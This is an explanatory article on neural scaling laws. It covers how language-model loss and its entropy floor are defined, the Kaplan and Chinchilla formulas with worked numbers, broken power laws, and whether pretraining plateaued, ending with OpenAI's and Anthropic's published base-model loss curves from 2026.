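# Could neural scaling laws stop, and would a plateau point to the architecture or to the training objective?

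## What is a neural scaling law?

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to training results, that relates a neural network's error to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training data, and the compute used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. The best-known scaling laws describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. As these models grew, their error fell along a curve smooth enough that developers could plan a large model from the results of much smaller ones. Whether that curve could flatten, and why, depends on what it measures and what each part of the formula represents.

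### Tokens, prediction and loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. The model uses the tokens so far, called the context, to compute the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the text by hand.

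The score for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Next token | Context | Probability given | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (start of text) | 0.05 | 3.00 |
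| really | I | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| like | I really | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| chocolate | I really like | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The mean of the four losses is 3.28 nats (a nat is the unit based on the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits). This mean is called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls it log-perplexity in the company's 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 27, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. If a second model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and matched the first on the other three tokens, its loss would be 2.93 and its perplexity about 19.

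A loss means little unless we know which text and which tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) it was measured with. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer but harder predictions per page. For this reason, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) warned in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that some of the constants in their formulas have no fundamental meaning.

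### The entropy floor

No predictor could bring the loss on ordinary text to zero, because the context does not fully determine the next word. Suppose that after a certain phrase, writers continue with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. A perfect predictor gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693 nats every time. A model that gives "tea" 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2 has a loss of 0.223 when the word is "tea" and 1.609 when it is "coffee", or 0.916 on average. Of that average, 0.693 comes from the unpredictability of the text and 0.223 from the model's wrong probabilities.

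The same split holds for every context and every model. Write p for the true probability of each possible next token in a given context and q for the model's probability. The expected loss is the sum of −p log q over the vocabulary. Replacing q by p × (q/p) breaks the logarithm in two:

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The term −Σ p log p is the entropy of the next token, which depends only on the text. The term Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Averaged over all contexts, the two terms add up to the expected loss. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive this for each context length in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in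 Language Models* (2026) gives it as an exact identity for any model.

The entropy term is the entropy floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The rest is the reducible loss. Nobody knows p for real text, so experiments measure only the sum of the two. A measured loss of 2 nats could come from a nearly perfect model of very unpredictable text or from a mediocre model of quite predictable text.

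The floor also depends on how much context the predictor can use. Extra context can lower the entropy of the next token but, as Cagnetta and colleagues note, never raise it. A reader who has the previous chapter may easily predict a name that looks arbitrary on its own page. A model with a short context window can therefore have a higher floor than one with a long window on the same text.

### The power laws of 2020

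Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how loss changes with scale by training transformers on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A transformer is a network in which the computation at each position can draw directly on all the earlier tokens in the window. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When one resource was scarce and the others ample, the loss followed a power law in the scarce one:

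| Scarce resource | Fitted loss in nats | Effect of ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | loss falls 16% |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | loss falls 20% |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | loss falls 11% |

A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the compute law assumes a model of the best size for each budget. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, so that the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent sets the slope. These exponents are small, and doubling the parameters takes only about 5% off the loss. (Why the curve has this shape at all is a matter of competing theories.)

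None of the three formulas includes a minimum loss above zero. Taken literally, the law for parameters gives a loss of 1 nat at 88 trillion parameters and keeps falling towards zero as models grow, but the loss can't reach zero because text has entropy. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend had to flatten before it reached zero, though they saw no sign of this within the range they tested.

Later the same year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict images, video and mathematical problems piece by piece, and found that a power law plus a constant fitted the loss well. They interpreted the constant as an estimate of the entropy of the data and the power-law part as an estimate of the divergence. They could not yet obtain a meaningful constant for language. Their interpretation assumes, as they stated,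 that a transformer of unlimited size with unlimited data could model the data exactly. If it could not, the constant would also include the errors that remained at unlimited scale. The constant is therefore best called the fitted floor, since it may lie above the entropy floor or miss it because of errors in the fit.

### The Chinchilla formula, with numbers

The form that most later work took up comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

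L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the fitted floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues took to correspond to the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the loss that comes from having only N parameters, because even the best transformer of that size falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the loss that comes from training on a finite sample, for a finite number of steps.

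Their best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those values into the formula gives

- for the limit on parameters, 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083
- for the limit on data, 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163
- in total, L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats, a perplexity of about 6.9

Running a transformer forwards takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments to the parameters, takes about four more. Training therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations, or about 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. If ten times as much compute is split evenly between N and D, each grows by a factor of the square root of ten, giving a model with 221 billion parameters trained on 4.4 trillion tokens. The parameter term then falls to 0.056, the data term to 0.118, and the loss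 to 1.86.

Increasing compute tenfold thus lowers the loss by about 0.07 nats. That is less than 4% of the total loss, but 29% of the part above the fitted floor. A further tenfold increase would lower it by about 0.05 nats.

The even division is the paper's main practical finding. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any new compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, the plan for shrinking the adjustments during training. The earlier work had used the same schedule for all its models, regardless of the number of tokens, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, shows how the division of compute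 affects performance. Its loss under the formula is 1.99, worse than Chinchilla's for a similar amount of compute, and Chinchilla did outperform it across a wide range of tests.

This work produced the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often deliberately use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run.

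The published constants need some care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a plot in the original paper and repeated the fit. They found that the printed constants had lost too much in rounding, and that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which one of the lead authors of the 2022 paper confirmed. Their own fit favours about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with how Chinchilla was trained, where the original constants imply about 70. Here is the worked example again under each set of constants:

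| Constants | Fitted floor | Loss, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss, ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.92 |

All three versions predict a gain of 0.05 to 0.07 nats from the tenfold increase in compute, but their estimates of the floor differ by about 0.12 nats. Curves that nearly match over the range of the experiments can still level off at different heights, so the formula is much better at predicting the gain from the next increase in compute than at predicting the floor. Even the example is an extrapolation, since Chinchilla has over four times as many parameters as the largest models in the fit.

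### Architecture and objective

A model's architecture is the structure of the network that computes its predictions, including the kinds of layers it has, how they connect, and how information from earlier tokens reaches the current one. The objective is the quantity that training optimises, such as next-token loss or a reward for solving a problem. A developer can change either one and keep the other, although people often use "transformer" and "next-token predictor" interchangeably.

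Kaplan and colleagues changed the architecture when they trained LSTMs alongside their transformers, on the same dataset and with the same context length. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. It can also learn by next-token loss, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues note in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, are known to scale differently from transformers. Henighan and colleagues changed the objective by taking transformers that had learned to predict images pixel by pixel and training them further to classify images into a fixed set of classes.

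Changing the architecture and changing the training objective have different effects on the loss. If the text and the available context stay fixed, a new architecture cannot move the entropy floor, because the entropy does not depend on the model. It can change only the size of the divergence, how fast it shrinks with scale, and whether it would ever vanish. A new objective changes what is being scored. A classifier's loss has its own floor, set by how far an image determines its label, and an average reward is not measured in nats. Next-token loss can still be measured on any model that gives probabilities to tokens, whatever objective trained it.

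Developers train current systems on more than one objective, in sequence. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, consists mostly of next-token prediction on a large corpus. It produces the base model, and the scaling laws above apply to that model. Post-training continues from the base model with example answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This stage teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems, and both OpenAI and Raschka describe it mainly as a way to bring out what the model already learned in pretraining.

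## What would count as a scaling law stopping?

When people say scaling has hit a wall, they may mean any of five events, and the scaling law fails in only one of them. The law does not cover how fast developers add parameters, data and compute, or how useful a model with a given loss will be.

| Event | What happens to the loss | Does the law still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The loss nears its floor | Total loss levels off, but each tenfold increase in compute still removes the same fraction of the part above the floor | Yes |
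| The reducible loss bends away from its power law | Each tenfold increase removes a smaller fraction than the one before | No |
| An input such as data, money or electric power stops growing | Loss levels off at a height set by the scarce input | Yes |
| Useful ability stops improving | Loss keeps falling as predicted | Yes |
| Spending grows more slowly | Loss falls as before for each unit of compute, but less each year | Yes |

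A shortage of one input can look just like a limit of the model. Take the Chinchilla formula and hold the data at 1.4 trillion tokens. The data term stays at 0.163 nats, so even an infinitely large model has a loss of 1.85, well above the fitted floor of 1.69. A developer who kept enlarging the model would see a plateau and might blame the transformer. With ten times the data, the plateau would drop to 1.78. (Whether text will really run short is a separate question.)

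Loss can also fall without a matching change in ability. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks, and warned that a smooth loss curve could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

A claim about a plateau also has to specify the training methods. One commenter on the forum post *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* argues that the dispute is about whether developers can keep getting the returns they have seen recently from the methods they already use. The commenter accepts that someone may always find a new method, but does not count an untried idea as a proven strategy. A second commenter agrees, and adds that people who expect scaling to plateau usually assume that progress in language-model AI will plateau with it, which does not follow.

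### The cost of halving the reducible loss

Diminishing returns are part of the scaling law, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. To see how steep they are, suppose that a developer always divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best way. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the result for the Chinchilla formula. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these into A/N^α and B/D^β gives both terms the same exponent, so that

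L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute then reduces the loss above the fitted floor by 30%. Halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute, since 2^(1/0.154) ≈ 90.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla's | Loss above the fitted floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.93 |
| 90 | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 8,100 | 0.06 | 1.75 |
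| 730,000 | 0.03 | 1.72 |

(The loss in the first row is slightly lower than the real Chinchilla's 1.94 because the printed constants favour a smaller model and more data.) Each step takes 90 times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by half as much, even though every row follows the law exactly.

In a plot of total loss, the constant floor makes the curve seem to bend even if the scaling law still holds. The three steps cut the total by 6%, then 3%, then less than 2%, whereas a pure power law would cut it by the same percentage each time. Testing whether the law has failed requires subtracting the floor first, but the estimates of the floor in the previous section differ by about 0.12 nats. That is as much as all the loss remaining above the floor at 90 times Chinchilla's compute.

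The exponent is uncertain too. Pearce and Song get 0.178 using the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, and with that exponent halving takes about 49 times the compute.

The pace of progress also depends on how fast developers increase compute. A 90-fold increase is about six and a half doublings. If developers double their compute every six months, the loss above the floor halves in a little over three years. If they double it once a year, the halving takes six and a half years. Moving from the first rate to the second would look like a slowdown in AI on a chart of loss against time, but it would not change the curve of loss against compute.

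### The breakdown that Kaplan and colleagues predicted

Kaplan and colleagues forecast in 2020 that their own scaling laws would break down. They had fitted one law relating loss to compute and another relating loss to data. Under their recipe for dividing compute, the number of training tokens grows slowly, as about 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. The data law gives the lowest loss achievable with a given number of tokens, and under this recipe that minimum falls only as about C^−0.03. Under the compute law, the loss falls faster, as C^−0.050, so at some budget the predicted loss is below the minimum.

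They put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They called these numbers highly uncertain, by up to a factor of ten in either direction, because small changes in the exponents move the crossing a long way. (The rounded constants printed in the paper put it nearer 10⁵ petaflop/s-days and 1.5 nats.)

At least one of the laws therefore had to fail by that point. Kaplan and colleagues went further and conjectured that the crossing marks the best performance transformer language models can reach. By then a model would have extracted all the reliable information in text, and 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy of language. The Chinchilla fit later gave a floor of 1.69, but this only weakly supports the conjecture because the two papers used different text and tokenizers.

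Gopher and Chinchilla each used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days, close to the predicted crossing. By then Hoffmann and colleagues had found that tokens should grow as about C^0.50. At that rate, the bound from Kaplan's data law falls as C^−0.048, almost parallel to the compute law. Starting from Chinchilla's token count, the two lines meet only at around 10³⁷ petaflop/s-days. That figure mixes constants from two papers and means little in itself, but it shows how much the contradiction depended on data growing slowly. The contradiction cannot arise in the Chinchilla formula, because a single equation contains both limits and both terms shrink at the same rate when compute is divided optimally.

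Hoffmann and colleagues compared Kaplan's rule with their own at a budget of 10²¹ operations. Under Kaplan's rule, the best model size was about 4.7 billion parameters, and under theirs it was about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

Researchers disagree about why the 2020 recipe from Kaplan and colleagues was off. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, and found that a schedule more than 25% longer than the training run clearly hurt the result. Pearce and Song attributed most of the difference to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, which left out those for the vocabulary and the positions. These hardly matter in large models, but they make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula and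 counted parameters in Kaplan's way over Kaplan's range of sizes. The best model size then seemed to grow with training compute C as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to Kaplan's C^0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 or 0.74 depending only on which parameters they counted, while changing the schedule made little difference.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's law on two datasets. They then removed the discrepancy by counting the compute used by the network's last layer, correcting the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and adjusting optimizer settings with scale. They too found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential. The Chinchilla paper's explanation was therefore probably incomplete, though both later studies support its rule for dividing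 compute.

The apparent limit came from the training recipe and the way of counting, and it disappeared without any change to the architecture or the objective. A future plateau could have a similar cause, so researchers would need to retune the training settings at each scale and vary the ratio of tokens to parameters before blaming transformers or next-token prediction.

That ratio also affects the fits. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and used them to predict runs with other ratios. Kaplan's formula reached a mean R² of 0.50 and Chinchilla's 0.78, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Some of the Kaplan formula's error arose because the fitting program never moved two of the constants from their starting values. An analyst with poorly chosen runs or a faulty fit could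 easily mistake such an error for a real bend.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that the best model size follows an exact power law in compute, but in their experiments it grew more slowly than that at large budgets. They left this slight curvature out of their analysis. It suggests that the largest models should be even smaller than the formula predicts, but it does not show that the reducible loss is levelling off.

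### Scaling laws with bends

A real bend in the reducible loss needs a formula that permits one. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed joining several power laws smoothly together. With one join, which they call a break, the formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as compute or data, y is the measure of performance, and a is the value that y approaches at unlimited scale. The break lies at x = d. Well below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. Well above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f), so the last factor becomes (x/d)^(−c₁) and the exponent changes to c₀ + c₁. A negative c₁ flattens the curve and a positive one steepens it. A smaller f makes the break sharper. Each additional break adds a bracket, and with no breaks the formula reduces to the ordinary power law plus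 a constant.

The bracket also shows why a break can come without warning. If the Chinchilla exponent dropped from 0.154 to 0.054 at 90 times Chinchilla's compute, with f = 0.2, the loss above the floor would be as follows.

| Compute, relative to the break | Without a break | With a break |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.094 |

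A tenth of the way to the break, the two columns differ by less than a ten-millionth of a nat. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training the same model from different random starting points changes the loss by about 0.02 nats. If large models vary as much, a developer comparing single runs would have to go about ten times past the break before they could distinguish the gap from random variation, even though the exponent had fallen by almost two thirds.

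Caballero and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. Each point on their curve averaged more than 1,000 training runs, yet they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included points from 720 examples or more. In a simulation without noise, they still needed points from at least 415 examples, practically at the break. They concluded that no existing method can predict what follows a sufficiently sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the largest run.

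Caballero and colleagues report that their broken law gave the best extrapolation on 75% of the language tasks they tried, but that figure combines test scores, translation and next-token loss. For next-token loss alone, their results cover five models trained on growing amounts of data. The broken law was the most accurate for three of them, by small margins. The ordinary power law plus a constant had a typical error below 0.2% for all five, compared with roughly 0.6% to 1.7% without the constant. Over the range they tested, including the constant, which sets a floor on the loss, improved accuracy far more than allowing for bends.

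Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough segments, the formula can fit any smooth curve. A good fit that includes a break is therefore poor evidence that the break is real, unless the fit also predicts the results of larger runs that the researchers left out when fitting.

### Trends that ended abruptly

The history of technology provides a broader argument against extrapolation. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then levelled off in the 2000s, and airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s. The earlier data showed no sign of the end in either case, and sceptics about scaling argue that a trend line never shows that it is about to stop.

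This is correct for a sharp break, as the addition experiment shows. The two historical cases, however, are about speed over time, and both trends ended largely because of what buyers and manufacturers chose to pay for. Chipmakers found further increases in clock speed too expensive for the benefit, and airlines came to care more about fuel than about speed. A scaling law relates loss to compute, so a decision to stop spending would end the series of points without bending the curve. The examples are a good reason to distrust forecasts that name a year, but they are much weaker evidence about how far the loss would fall if someone did pay for a larger run.

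Fitted laws can also contain signs of their own limits. One is the constant in the Chinchilla formula, although its value is uncertain. Another is the crossing that Kaplan and colleagues found, which correctly showed that their equations could not all remain true, well before anyone had trained a model of that size. The mistake was to suppose that the models would stop improving when the equations failed.

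Earlier points on a scaling curve cannot rule out a sharp flattening or a sharp improvement, and the break in the addition task was an improvement. Kaplan's compute law held over eight factors of ten, which is some reason to expect a well-tuned law to hold for one or two more. It is a much weaker reason to expect five more, especially if developers have to change the data or the training recipe along the way.

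## Has pretraining flattened since 2020?

The loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed from early 2023 to late 2025, then fell quickly in 2026. The company published the figures only in November 2026. Until then, people relied on leaks, product launches and test scores to argue about whether scaling had stalled.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, supports the scaling law. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to smaller models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the resulting curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of company code. However, the report omits the model's size, data and total compute, and OpenAI published no such curve for GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

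### Orion and the missing large models

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, which OpenAI had been training as the successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Gemini fell short of Google's expectations, and that Anthropic's largest new model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was behind schedule.

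*It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, suggested that the pattern of model releases fit a flattening of pretraining. For a year the leading companies had released small and medium-sized models but no large ones. Anthropic had removed the promise of a Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year" from its website. Smaller models also kept overtaking the larger ones of the previous generation. By the companies' own accounts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on a number of benchmarks, and the small Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro.

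The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote instead that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic was using it in-house to write training data and score answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Large models also cost more to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a new Opus once it could move most of the ability into a Sonnet. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with Orion.

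Both accounts could be true, because nobody on either side published loss figures. A model can reach the loss its scaling curve predicts and still disappoint people who hoped for another improvement as large as GPT-4's.

OpenAI released Orion, its largest model so far, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-5 followed in August, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, new reinforcement learning methods gave more improvement for the money, so OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Because compute fell from one flagship to the next, outsiders could not tell from the products whether more compute would have lowered the loss.

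### Who thought scaling was ending, and why

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years one of the strongest believers in scale, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. A month later, at the NeurIPS conference, he said that pretraining as we know it would end because the supply of internet text is limited, even though computers keep getting faster.

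Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had been making a different case since his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He expected models to stay unreliable however far developers scaled them, and wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic tools, which are programs that follow explicit rules. He has kept to this view, and in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) he attributed much of the recent progress on software tasks to code interpreters, verification and the software harnesses around the models, more than to scaling the models.

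Sara Hooker, former head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that training compute had become a poor guide to performance, partly because small models now often outperform much larger ones.

By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he would bet on the scaling laws continuing but was not certain, calling them "empirical regularities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He had seen people predict an end several times before, and each time researchers had found a way past the obstacle. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that there was no wall.

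These people were partly addressing different questions. If text runs short, as Sutskever expected, the loss levels off even though the scaling law holds. Marcus and Hooker were writing about what models can do, including for a given amount of compute, so neither a falling loss nor a flat one would show whether they were right.

### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) both describe the test text as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that OpenAI keeps out of training. Because these are base models, the losses don't reflect any later gains from post-training, tools or step-by-step reasoning.

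OpenAI gives rounded values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and "below 0.8" for its recent models. Anthropic published more exact numbers in a reply in December, according to two Chinese technology outlets, in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

| Model | First public release | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity |
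|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Code is more predictable than prose, which is why all these losses are far below Chinchilla's.

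The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out four months apart, but by only 0.008 over the next two years, from GPT-4 to o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found little difference in loss even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He thinks OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

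GPT-4.5 is the exception, with a loss of 0.876 in the middle of the flat stretch. OpenAI then went back to base models with a loss close to GPT-4's, and GPT-5.5 later scored about the same as GPT-4.5. So pretraining a larger model did lower the loss in those years, and the curve looks flat partly because OpenAI chose to build its main products on cheaper models. The figures also support The Information's report about Orion, since the loss fell less than half as much from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

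METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series. In this fit, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR estimated the speed-up at four to ten times and found no comparable acceleration in a broad index of ability.

The loss fell about 17 times as far between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra as it did between GPT-4 and o3, and in less time. A fitted break is weak evidence by itself, but this change is too large to depend on exactly where METR placed the break.

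Pachocki expects more new capabilities once models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. At METR's second rate, getting there from 0.732 would take two and a half to four months, but that extrapolation is based on less than a year of data. OpenAI also doesn't know the entropy floor of its test set and expects the loss to fall more slowly near it, according to Mint's *Explained*.

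### Could the shape come from the measurement?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible.

One candidate is the tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with about 100,000 entries, and GPT-4o uses one with about 200,000. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same file needs fewer of them. It might take, say, 960 tokens instead of 1,000.

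- GPT-4, at 0.91 per token, has a total loss of 910 nats on the file.
- GPT-4o, at 0.904 per token, has a total loss of 868 nats.

GPT-4o would then be almost 5% better at predicting the file, although the two losses per token are nearly the same. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the model really improved in 2024 even though the curve is flat there. The 2024 change cannot explain the fall in 2026, though. A tokenizer change could have produced that fall only if the new tokenizer split the same code into about 19% more tokens than the old one.

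The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits, but this matters less because every model predicts the same text. A run of unusually difficult code raises all the losses together and mostly cancels out when we compare two models. If the gap between two models varies by about 1 nat from token to token, the standard error of the average gap over 10,000 independent tokens is 0.01 nats. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real error would be somewhat larger. A test of that size could not separate o1 from o3, which differ by 0.002, but it could easily detect the 0.14 gap between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

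A harder problem is that all the text comes from one company's code. The loss there could fall faster than on other text if OpenAI put more code into its training data, or trained on other parts of the same codebase. If the snapshot contains software libraries from 2024, GPT-4 could not have learned them, and a later model would score better just by having newer training data. Scoring each model with its own full context window would also lower the later models' losses. OpenAI's figures cannot rule out any of these effects. They would make the fall in 2026 partly specific to this codebase, so generalising from it requires the same models' losses on other text.

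Ordinary differences in training can also shift the loss. In the Anthropic reply, which 机器之心 summarises, the author lists ways a developer could make a base model's loss look worse without harming the final product. The developer could change how the learning rate shrinks at the end of pretraining, add a second objective, or leave a mismatch in format between the training data and the test. He was warning about what companies might do under a future limit on loss, but these choices also vary between honest training runs, so small differences in loss between OpenAI's models may have nothing to do with how good the models are.

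### Anthropic's curve

For twelve days, the series had data from only one laboratory. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心 gives the loss values.

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
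| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss with their own test data and units, so the shapes of their curves can be compared but the loss values can't, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Microsoft's head of AI made the same objection to comparing laboratories when OpenAI first proposed the measure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

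Anthropic's curve has a similar but less dramatic shape. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year, or about two and a half times as fast, from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November 2026. Some of that difference arises because the curve dates older models by their release and the newest one by when it existed inside the company, which makes the end look steeper. Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August 2026, practically the level customers later got with Fable 5.2.

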